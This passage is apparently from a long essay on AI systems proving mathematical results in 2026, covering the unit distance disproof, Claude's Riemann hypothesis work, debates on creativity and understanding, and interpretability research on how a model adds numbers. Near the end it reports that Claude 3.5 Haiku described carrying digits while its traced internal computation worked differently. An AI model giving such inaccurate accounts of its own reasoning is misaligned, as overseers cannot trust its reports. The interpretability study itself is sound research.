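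The mathematician Terence Tao works out the trade-off in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on his blog What's new. Suppose the system has $D$ coordinates and we use $t$ primes of about size $T$. If everything goes well,

$$\text{neighbours of each point} \approx 2^{Dt/2}, \qquad n \approx T^{Dt/2},$$

which means that each point has about $n^{\log 2/\log T}$ neighbours at the chosen distance. The exponent depends on the size of the primes but not on $D$. Erdős kept $D$ at 2 and used more and more primes, which makes $T$ grow and drives the exponent towards 0. The model kept the primes and let $D$ grow, so the exponent stays above 0. With primes near 100, for example, the formulas give 2 neighbours for 100 points, 4 for 10,000 and 8 for a million, and the pattern continues forever.

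In *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (2026), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, compares this to a simpler trick. He points out that the set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} has 26 different sums of two members but only 25 differences. If we instead take lists of $d$ members from the set and add or subtract them place by place, there are $26^d$ sums and $25^d$ differences, so this tiny advantage grows with $d$.

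Doing the same with distances is harder. The points must lie in a plane, so the proof takes a finite piece of a lattice in many dimensions and projects it onto the plane. Large number systems also usually lack unique factorisation into primes, so some choices of factors don't correspond to any number in the system. The proof therefore sorts the choices into classes. If there are far more choices than classes, many choices must share a class, and comparing these yields numbers of length exactly 1. The proof also needs systems with arbitrarily large $D$ in which the chosen primes still split fully and unique factorisation fails only to a limited extent. In 1964, Golod and Shafarevich had provided a way to build infinite towers of such systems.

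These complications make the exponent much smaller than the rough formula suggests. The original proof didn't give a figure for it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by nine outside mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), simplified the proof and got an exponent of about $1 + 6 \times 10^{-38}$. One of the nine, Sawin, sharpened every step in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) and reached 1.014114. By July the record was 1.0358, according to *What's new*.

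An exponent of 1.014 is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture, but we will never see the improvement over his grid in practice. If we take the best constant in his formula and ignore smaller terms, the grid gives more unit distances until $n$ has about $10^{21}$ digits.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI says that it built the model for general reasoning, not for mathematics, and did not target it at this problem in particular. Its researchers were testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. cuberoot.me's *Planar Unit Distance Problem* reproduces the company's statement on its use of AI, according to which an AI system also wrote the wording of the problem. People examined the model's answer only after an automatic grader had rated it correct with high confidence. The request therefore set a task whose answer could be checked, and it left open whether the conjecture was true.

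Outsiders could check the proof, but they couldn't see how the model had found it. Scientific American reported that no external expert had seen the original output, only an edited version of the model's train of thought. OpenAI published a "rewritten summary", *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*. In it, the model first tries many ideas that fail. One is to choose 20 steps of length 1 in different directions and mark every point reached by some selection of them. This gives about a million points, but each has only about 20 neighbours at distance 1, which the summary calls "cute, but much weaker" than Erdős's grid. Replacing each point with a cluster and using the corners of regular polygons also fail. The summary then raises the possibility that the best arrangements might need coordinates from enormously complicated number systems, and that this might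 be "a source of possible counterexamples".

The summary reads like a good mathematician's notebook, but an editor can make a search look tidier than it was, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many failed attempts were left out. One reader of Aschieri's essay on the proof suspected that the company's mathematicians had quietly tuned the model to the problem, which contradicts OpenAI's account.

There is some evidence that no special tuning was necessary. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working together on the same problem without internet access, produced a 22-page draft after 15 rounds, with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. However, the researchers already knew the answer, so the exact wording of their request matters. Telling the system to look for a counterexample would have helped it significantly.

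### What the nine mathematicians wrote

Alon and colleagues agree that the proof is correct and clever. They differ on how much it took to find it.

Arul Shankar credited the model with original and ingenious ideas and identified two changes from Erdős's approach. The proof fixes the primes and varies the number system, a familiar move in parts of number theory, and it lets the size of the systems grow, which is much less common. Even so, he called it a very "human" proof.

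Bloom was surprised, but less so once he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it generalised Erdős's grid. He explained why people had missed it by listing what a good mathematician would have had to do:

1. spend significant time on the conjecture in the first place;
2. seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős had often said he believed it;
3. think it worth a long effort to extend the grid to other number systems;
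4. know enough of the relevant theory to see that existing theorems could finish the job.

If one capable mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

The third condition was especially hard to meet. Sawin pointed out that any larger number system, if kept fixed, gives Erdős's bound again, so the natural first experiment suggests that the choice of system makes no difference. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size. He had considered letting them grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He thinks AI systems may have an advantage because they can pursue such approaches for longer without being overwhelmed.

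Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one and they had spent as long on it as they did studying the model's solution. This is plausible, but whoever assembled them would have had to know to look for a counterexample and to include number theorists. Wood herself said that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a team before the model's proof. Her claim is therefore good evidence that the proof was within human reach, but weaker evidence that it was easy to find.

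Wood also complained that the model's paper did not cite closely related work. Mathematicians assume that a person who leaves out such work didn't know it, but they can't assume this about a model that has presumably trained on much of the literature. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already built towers of number systems in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the proof needs. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar sorting argument for another purpose. It is therefore hard to tell which parts came from the model's training data, though no one had combined them before. Wood added that a single success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong.

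Gowers at first misunderstood a video call and thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it had found a counterexample. A proof seemed to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky. He stressed that he wasn't claiming this had happened, and he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. His relief may not have lasted, because within months, as Aschieri reports, an OpenAI model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known statement about networks from 1973.

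### Measuring a proof by its hints

Gowers then tried to say what makes a proof hard to find. His group at Cambridge had been discussing a measure called *hint length*, the number of bits in the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so 3 bits can pick out one hint from a list of eight.

On its own, this measure has a flaw. An expert who hasn't been given a hint of $k$ bits can try all $2^k$ possibilities, and a long enough hint is simply the whole proof. Gowers therefore suggested a score of roughly

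$$2^k + t,$$

where $k$ is the number of bits of help and $t$ is the time an expert then needs to rebuild the proof. Here is an invented example, with time in hours:

| Bits of help, $k$ | Hours to rebuild the proof, $t$ | Score, $2^k + t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,001 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,016 |
| 8 | 60 | 316 |
| 12 | 5 | 4,101 |

The best series of hints for this proof has 8 bits and a score of 316. With less help, the expert spends too long on the proof, and with more, there are too many possible hints to guess. Gowers admitted that the score ignores the time spent exploring wrong hints. In the example, spending 60 hours on each of the 256 possible series would take 15,360 hours.

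The value of a hint must also reflect how surprising it is. "Look for a counterexample" gives 1 bit of information to someone who thinks the conjecture is as likely to be false as true, but 5 bits to an expert who gives it only one chance in 32 of being false. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

His list of hints for this proof starts with that one. The next is "Take the best known construction and generalize it", which he thought would lead an expert fairly quickly to larger number systems. Sawin suggested the last hint, letting the systems grow while keeping the primes in them small, and thought it would help a lot but might not reduce the rest to an exercise.

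Gowers gave no figures, but his impression was that the hints are fairly short in total. If they came to 20 bits, there would be about a million possible series of hints, and a system that can discard most of them quickly might go through them all. At 60 bits there would be about $10^{18}$, too many to go through. Gowers guessed that a much longer series would have led to the proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz that nearly settled a related Erdős problem, on how few different distances $n$ points can have. So models might have a special advantage at proofs that need few but unlikely hints. He did not expect this to last, since he saw no obvious sign in the published reasoning that the model explores possible hints less efficiently than people do.

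### From proofs to requests

Gowers uses hints to measure proofs, and we extend his idea to machines. The argument about mere computers depends on whether anyone told the system how to do the task, which is a matter of degree. We can count the bits of help that the asker and the designers gave with this particular result, beyond stating the task. The less help they had to give, the less the system resembles a mere computer.

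One of de Prony's clerks needed to be given every step. EQP found the fifteen steps of its proof itself, but McCune had to choose a promising target and set a length limit. OpenAI's model apparently needed to be given only the problem.

Needing little help isn't evidence of intelligence if the task is easy. Wang's program needed no hints for the theorems in *Principia*, but an expert wouldn't need any either. The relevant measure is how much less help the system needed than an expert would have. Time also matters, because McCarthy's machine, which tries every text, needs no hints but would never finish a hard proof in practice.

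This way of counting also covers help given after the system has produced its answers. Someone who gets 1,024 attempted proofs from a system and picks out the only good one has supplied 10 bits. At OpenAI, an automatic grader made the first selection, so people supplied little of this kind of help. Choosing the problem from a list doesn't help anyone find the proof, but it affects how impressed we should be, because a system that tries many problems can solve a few by luck. The number theorist Daniel Litt, another of the nine, noted that the best autonomous results had come from working through whole lists.

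Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, describes a less famous case. In April 2026, Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics and had not yet been to university, used ChatGPT to solve an Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Specialists had always started by translating the problem into the language of probability. ChatGPT used a different strategy, which surprised them. With his background, Price presumably could not have told it how to do this. He routinely asks ChatGPT to find errors in its own proofs and try again, but that advice would be the same for any problem and supplies only a few bits of information.

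Hint length already allows for any help the model got from the papers it was trained on, because Gowers's experts are supposed to know the literature too. Neither the papers nor the request specified which of the papers' ideas to combine for this problem. The number of bits is harder to defend, because it depends on which experts one has in mind and how one encodes the hints. It can therefore separate the clerk from OpenAI's model but not settle close cases.

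### What kind of creativity it was

The disproof is creative by Boden's definition, since it was new in history, surprised nearly everyone and has proved valuable. Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues had used a similar construction to disprove another old conjecture, about sets of real numbers that have few different sums and few different products. In *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026), Pohoata applied the idea to a problem about polynomials and proposed the name "vertical amplification" for it. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) also builds on number systems like those in the disproof.

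The proof best fits combination, one of Boden's three kinds of creativity. It applies deep number theory to a question about points in a plane, and all its main tools already existed. It also took a good deal of exploration to find number systems with the right properties.

The case for the third kind, changing the rules of a style of thinking, rests on the decision to keep the primes fixed and let the systems grow. This was a real change in discrete geometry but not in number theory, where researchers had already used the same sort of towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions.

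Tao describes a later construction that makes the change look smaller. It came from work with Anthropic's Mythos model and uses less advanced number theory. The number of primes and the size of the system grow together, and its bound lies between Erdős's and OpenAI's. Tao can easily imagine someone finding this version first, as a fairly natural modification of Erdős's, and someone else then improving it to get OpenAI's, without anyone making one large leap. How radical an idea seems therefore depends partly on which steps towards it people already know.

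### The recombination objection

Many critics conclude that AI recombines existing ideas without creating new theory. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), published on the site Schneier on Security a few months after OpenAI's announcement, two writers divided AI's successes in mathematics into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. They had not yet seen an AI system develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. But they agreed that choosing the right direction and noticing an unexpected connection are forms of creativity, and they expected AI to overcome this limitation sooner rather than later.

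Aschieri is more critical. He treats the proof as an example of mechanical intelligence, in which a model with enormous knowledge tried many techniques and kept trying one until it worked. He contrasts it with the work of Hannah Cairo, who at 17 disproved a forty-year-old conjecture about waves. In his view, her construction was conceptually new, and other mathematicians later used her methods elsewhere.

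In a later essay, Aschieri decided that "mechanical" sounded dismissive and renamed the two kinds of intelligence. *Analytic* intelligence solves problems with ideas already in the premises, the conclusion or the established techniques of the literature. *Synthetic* intelligence makes new concepts that are worth having in their own right. His example is linear algebra, which took two centuries to develop from tables of coefficients into the abstract theory students learn today. He suspects that the usual training discourages making new concepts, because it rewards a model for solving problems but not for spending thousands of steps on a concept that doesn't yet solve anything.

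The contrast with Cairo is weaker than it looks, because other people have also used the method in OpenAI's proof. If such use is a sign that a method was conceptually new, it counts for both. Aschieri could answer that the towers were old, but then the test is whether the parts were new, and much admired human work fails it. Litt compares the proof to Dvir's solution of the finite-field Kakeya problem and Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which were short, clever arguments that settled well-known questions. One of Aschieri's readers points out that Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture with machinery that Richard Hamilton had developed. Few people would call Perelman's work mechanical. Aschieri accepts that many mathematicians have built successful careers on analytic skills.

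The objection is also too easy to make in hindsight. We can trace each part of a finished proof to an earlier source, and Tsimerman warned that it is always tempting to declare the result obvious. Aschieri's definition counts ideas as analytic even if they are merely similar to existing ones, and without a limit on how similar they must be, almost any proof could qualify.

Still, inventing a tool is different from using one. Someone had to invent the tools Perelman used, and nobody claims that OpenAI's model did anything comparable. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's work in mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Bloom thought some people in the field might be a little disappointed, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have brought powerful new geometric tools and the counterexample did not.

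Linear algebra is a demanding standard, though, since no single person invented it either. Aschieri proposes a fairer test. If models are routinely solving very difficult problems by the end of 2027 but still haven't created important new concepts, he will conclude that they have reached a fundamental limit.

Even if he is right, the objection doesn't make the model a mere computer, because it concerns how creative or intelligent the work was, not who specified the steps. Mathematicians had published the ingredients of this proof, but nobody had told the model to combine them.

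## The Riemann hypothesis, August and November 2026

OpenAI's model apparently needed only the statement of its problem. In the same year, two Anthropic employees had the company's model, Claude, work on the Riemann hypothesis, and they gave it very different amounts of help. The first could offer no mathematics, and Claude failed at the task but proved something else. The second was an expert who had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, and he and Claude proved the hypothesis together.

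### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number $t$, about one number in $\ln t$ is prime, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, so near a million it is about one in 14. A formula called the logarithmic integral adds up these proportions to estimate how many primes there are up to $x$:

| $x$ | Primes up to $x$ | Estimate | Error | $\sqrt{x}$ |
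|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 1,229 | 1,246 | 17 | 100 |
| $10^6$ | 78,498 | 78,628 | 130 | 1,000 |
| $10^8$ | 5,761,455 | 5,762,209 | 754 | 10,000 |
| $10^{10}$ | 455,052,511 | 455,055,615 | 3,104 | 100,000 |

The Riemann hypothesis amounts to the claim that the error never gets much larger than $\sqrt{x}$, or more exactly, that it stays below a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$ however large $x$ becomes.

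Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \dots = \prod_{p \text{ prime}} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}.$$

The product on the right has one factor for each prime, so the function contains information about the primes. The variable $s$ can be a complex number, and Riemann extended the function to values of $s$ for which the sum does not converge. Apart from some well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers, every zero of the function has a real part between 0 and 1. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the estimate, and a zero with real part $\beta$ adds one that grows roughly like $x^\beta$. Riemann hypothesized that $\beta$ is always $\frac12$, which would put all these zeros on one vertical line, the *critical line*.

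Hardly anyone thought the Riemann hypothesis was false. Pagel notes that computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion cases, and Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". So nobody needed a hint about whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, whereas choosing between the two had been much of the difficulty with the unit distance problem.

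### "Take a real stab"

In August Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model working on parts of the task. They wrote hundreds of short programs, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, the pieces of words in which a model writes. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

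Mathematicians had earlier shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros are on the critical line. Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent but did not prove the hypothesis. It then had subagents look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch and search 54 papers for an earlier proof. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, checked the argument, and two outside experts examined the paper.

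The result depends heavily on earlier human work. In 1973 Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros, but they relied on assuming that the hypothesis was true. Aryan, and then a group of four that included Dan Goldston, one of the two outside experts, found ways to use the techniques without that assumption. Claude combined their results with Bombieri's 2000 paper. Roughly speaking, Claude put the zeros into a single algebraic expression in which those on the line count as positive and those off it as negative, then found a lower limit for how many are positive. A simple inequality shows how this can work. If some numbers add up to a positive total $T$ and their squares add up to $S$, then at least $T^2/S$ of the numbers are positive. For example, if ten numbers add up to 8 and their squares add up to 10, then at least 6.4 of them must be positive, which means at least seven.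 Anthropic's mathematicians thought the bold step was to treat the positive and negative parts together.

Howlett interviewed James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, for *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*. Maynard said that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one, but he saw no way to get from it to the hypothesis itself. Even a result covering 100 per cent of the zeros would not have been enough, because there are infinitely many zeros and exceptions could remain. Similarly, the share of whole numbers that are squares shrinks towards zero, so 100 per cent of whole numbers are non-squares, but there are still infinitely many squares.

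Sumner had set a checkable task, and Claude failed at it. Nobody asked for the result Claude produced, so it had to choose what to pursue, as in an open task. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Howlett that the result was further evidence that AI can do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". That seems fair, but the choice was easier than in a truly open task. Mathematicians had been raising this percentage for years, so Claude already had a question people thought worth asking and a number to beat. Lenat had to write rules to tell AM what was interesting, whereas Claude could get this from the literature. The case is good evidence that a model can find a promising problem among those people recognise, but not that it can pose a new one.

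Sumner's encouragement contained no mathematics and would have been the same for any problem, but it mattered because the first session had ended in failure and Claude tried again only because he told it to. It would also help to know how often such requests lead to anything, but companies have little reason to announce the attempts that end after 650 failed ideas.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved it

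On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis itself. As a student he had planned to attempt the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might be useful. By his account, he set the direction by trying to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a realistic setting that resembled the simplified one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His published timeline starts on 6 October, and he finished less than six weeks later, on the night of 15 November.

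The proof descends from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on an easier relative of the hypothesis. That version concerns the number of solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Suppose there are $N$ solutions, and someone constructs a polynomial of degree $d$ that is zero at each of them $m$ times over. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting repeats, so

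$$N m \le d, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad N \le \frac{d}{m}.$$

If a polynomial has degree 1,000 and every solution counts ten times, it has at most 100 distinct solutions. The repeats lower the limit, and mathematicians detect them by differentiating. For example, $(x-3)^2$ and its derivative $2(x-3)$ are both zero at 3, so 3 counts twice. But one can't differentiate whole numbers in the usual way, so it was hard to see what could replace the repeats for ordinary primes.

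Alpöge and Claude replaced them with *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain takes the place of one more repeat. Claude suggested a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the primes up to $X$, or about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this length would astonish other mathematicians. He admits he has little mastery of this part of the subject.

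*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. First, the lifts and a good deal of other number theory show that certain combinations of prime-counting errors don't rise much above $\sqrt{x}$ over long stretches, however far out one looks. Second, a zero to the right of the critical line would eventually make the errors exceed that limit, so there is none. Third, because the zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, there can't be one to the left either. The last two stages are well understood, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

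### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. It took up 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) They had confirmed four things:

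1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier, really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The files compile without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
3. The theorem that the files prove is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two separate comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to several checking programs by different people. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

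The third check matters because nobody could read 17 million lines to make sure they don't prove a subtly different statement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo and found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a more general hypothesis about a family of functions related to zeta.

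On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, under 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein reports that it also passed all the checks.

### Whether it contains new ideas

A checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that it is original, and so far nobody seems able to say with much confidence whether this one is. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). Alpöge's four-page sketch didn't help much. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean version was the only reason to take it seriously. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for Jack Thorne's talk on the proof, according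 to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

People trying to write the argument out have made partial progress. Rubinstein wrote a guide with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November it was 265 pages long. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory, but does not fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation, but also leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved. Neither completes the hard first stage, where any new ideas would most likely be. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof", but did not name any.

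The neuroscientist Tony Zador is more doubtful. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and he compares Claude's approach to the brute force that the chess computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Pagel disagrees, saying that nobody can solve such problems by brute force and that the systems work more like a research team, trying several strategies and abandoning dead ends. Pagel's view is stronger, since a search without very good guidance would get no further with a proof this long than the British Museum algorithm. The search may still have been messy. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alpöge's guess about the argument: "I bet most is unnecessary in the end."

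Even if Zador is right that the proof contains no new kind of mathematics, it could be highly original. Zador recalls Terence Tao saying in March that such a problem would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Using theta lifts to imitate Stepanov's repeats sounds like such a connection. Critics could then raise the recombination objection again, as they did over the unit distance problem.

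### How much of it was Alpöge's

If the argument about mere computers depends on how little the asker supplies, Alpöge's result looks like weaker evidence than Sumner's, though it is more famous. Alpöge gave Claude a strategy chosen with years of specialised knowledge, whereas Sumner gave it no idea of how to proceed. In terms of hint length, a strategy like that counts for far more than "keep going". Quanta Magazine wrote that Alpöge's result, unlike other recent ones, "seems to have required the expertise of the human guiding it". A sceptic could say that a very good mathematician used a very good tool, much as McCune used EQP.

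Claude would count as a mere computer only if someone had laid down the steps, and Alpöge could not have laid down steps in a field he hasn't mastered. A supervisor who suggests that a doctoral student combine two ideas deserves a share of the credit, but nobody concludes that the student only followed instructions. Alpöge's and Claude's contributions are also hard to separate even at the start, because Alpöge had worked closely with Claude for months before he arrived at the strategy.

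Another way to judge the remaining work is to ask whether an expert with the same hints could have done it. Alpöge is the only expert known to have had them, and he says he couldn't keep up. His account is useful evidence, although he works for Anthropic and announced the proof the day after the company's stock market debut. He denies that the timing was a publicity move. Anthropic published detailed transcripts of the August sessions. In November Alpöge published the code and a short note, so outsiders can check every step of the proof but must mostly take his word for who contributed what.

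The August result is therefore better evidence that a model can do new mathematics without being told how, while the November proof is better evidence of how far it can get from a good start.

Mathematicians also disagree about who should be credited in papers. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them have signed since June, says that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans" and that automated systems should have neither. Timothy Gowers observed that nobody had credited a human with solving the unit distance problem, and he thought this was right, although the model had relied on some difficult human mathematics. Among companies, OpenAI signs its papers "OpenAI", Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers.

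David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, explained to Quanta Magazine why this is so hard to settle. An author used to have the idea, write the text, take responsibility for mistakes and answer questions about the work. Holmes thinks a language model cannot fulfil all of these roles. However, only the first has much to do with whether a system is a mere computer. A model can't be embarrassed by an error in print, but that isn't evidence about where the idea came from. Alpöge is in the opposite position, since he has taken responsibility for an argument he can't yet fully explain.

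### The objection from understanding

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that the proof isn't much of an achievement, even if the theorem is true. For most of history, they say, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. They hold that a proof must be *intelligible*, so that people can follow it, and *shareable*, so that they can pass its ideas on. Someone who works through such a proof gets their own reasons to believe the theorem and doesn't have to trust anybody. Mathematicians have often treated formal proof as the ideal because a machine can check it, but De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of unreadable formal proofs should make them reconsider.

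Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do its job. A flawed proof can be very valuable, as when Alfred Kempe's mistaken 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem introduced methods that Appel and Haken later built on. To argue that correctness is not sufficient, they discuss the philosopher Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that can tell whether any given mathematical statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people develop new concepts and methods while searching for proofs and would no longer have a reason to search.

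The mathematician David Bessis made a related argument before the November proof, in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He follows the Fields medalist Bill Thurston, who wrote, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis is best known for solving a long-standing conjecture in his field, but the key to it was a definition from another paper, which he never submitted to a journal. He considers the definition the greater achievement. He argues that solving a famous conjecture used to prove that someone had found a new concept, because nobody could solve it without one. With AI, he thinks, a solution no longer proves this.

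His evidence comes from First Proof, a set of ten research questions that eleven mathematicians released in February 2026. Daniel Litt estimated that AI systems had collectively solved six to eight of the questions. He also noticed that the human solutions often introduced useful new objects and terms, while the models "usually just plow ahead".

Most of this objection is about what mathematics is for, not whether the prover is intelligent. Bessis himself says he never wrote down his best theorem, apart from a remark at the bottom of a slide. He never shared the proof, and it added little to anyone else's understanding, but it would be absurd to conclude that he wasn't intelligent when he thought of it. The objection that Claude doesn't understand its own proof is Searle's objection to all programs, and it would apply just as much if the proof were six pages long and beautifully written.

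Bessis's point about concepts is harder to dismiss. People admire someone who solves a great problem partly because they assume the solver saw something new. If models can solve such problems without new concepts, that assumption is wrong for models, just as a similar assumption about computing logarithms was wrong for de Prony's clerks. To tell whether this happened in November, mathematicians will have to look for new concepts in the hard part of the proof.

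It is also too early to call the proof unintelligible. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824. Explanations of AI proofs have come much faster. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist in France, confirmed Claude's August result by a more intuitive route and went beyond it within two months. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by October human experts had already worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under this weaker hypothesis, the zeros need only stay a fixed distance from the right-hand edge of the strip where they can occur.

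In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao asks mathematicians to give more credit for this sort of work, including finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) also proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations". Martin Bridson, president of the institute that offers a million dollars for solving the problem, said of the November proof that the journey to "real understanding" would be "long and difficult" (ABC News, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026).

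Some human proofs are also beyond nearly everyone. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills well over 10,000 journal pages, and few people could claim to follow all of it. Landymore reports that Alpöge's written version runs to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had earlier given a figure of 250,000, which he admitted was a joke. The main difference, though, is that each part of the classification had an author who understood it when they wrote it. If anyone or anything understood the parts of the November proof that Alpöge could not follow, it was Claude, and we can't tell whether it did by reading the proof.

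## What happens inside a model that adds 36 and 59

Reading a proof doesn't reveal how a model found it, but researchers can examine the numbers inside a model while it works. They have made the most progress on tasks much easier than proving a theorem. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59.

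### Two paths to 95

The model works on the sum along two paths at once. One path estimates the total, as components that stand for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activate others that stand for "about 92". The other path deals only with last digits, and finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the rough total with the last digit to get 95.

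Neither path could produce 95 alone, but together they can. If the rough total of 92 is off by at most 4, the answer lies between 88 and 96, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. A child at school would add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1. Like the child, the model uses a memorised table of single-digit sums, but it uses the rough total instead of carrying.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. They also traced this longer conversation and found the same two paths, so the description was wrong. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, whereas training directly shaped how it adds.

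Other models may do something similar. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, a curve that turns as it climbs. They propose that these models add using a "Clock" algorithm. On a clock face with ten hours, for example, moving 9 hours forward from 6 leads to 5. The position around the helix could give the last digit of the sum, and the height could give its rough size.

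### How the researchers traced it

The method, which a companion paper called *Circuit Tracing* sets out, has three stages:

1. A model's neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute model, in which 30 million *features* take the place of the neurons. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.
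2. They gave the substitute a prompt, mapped which features activated which others, and dropped the weakest connections.
3. The map is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they went back to the original, suppressed or replaced some features, and checked whether the output changed as the map predicted.

Their simplest example is the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The map showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would not have done this.

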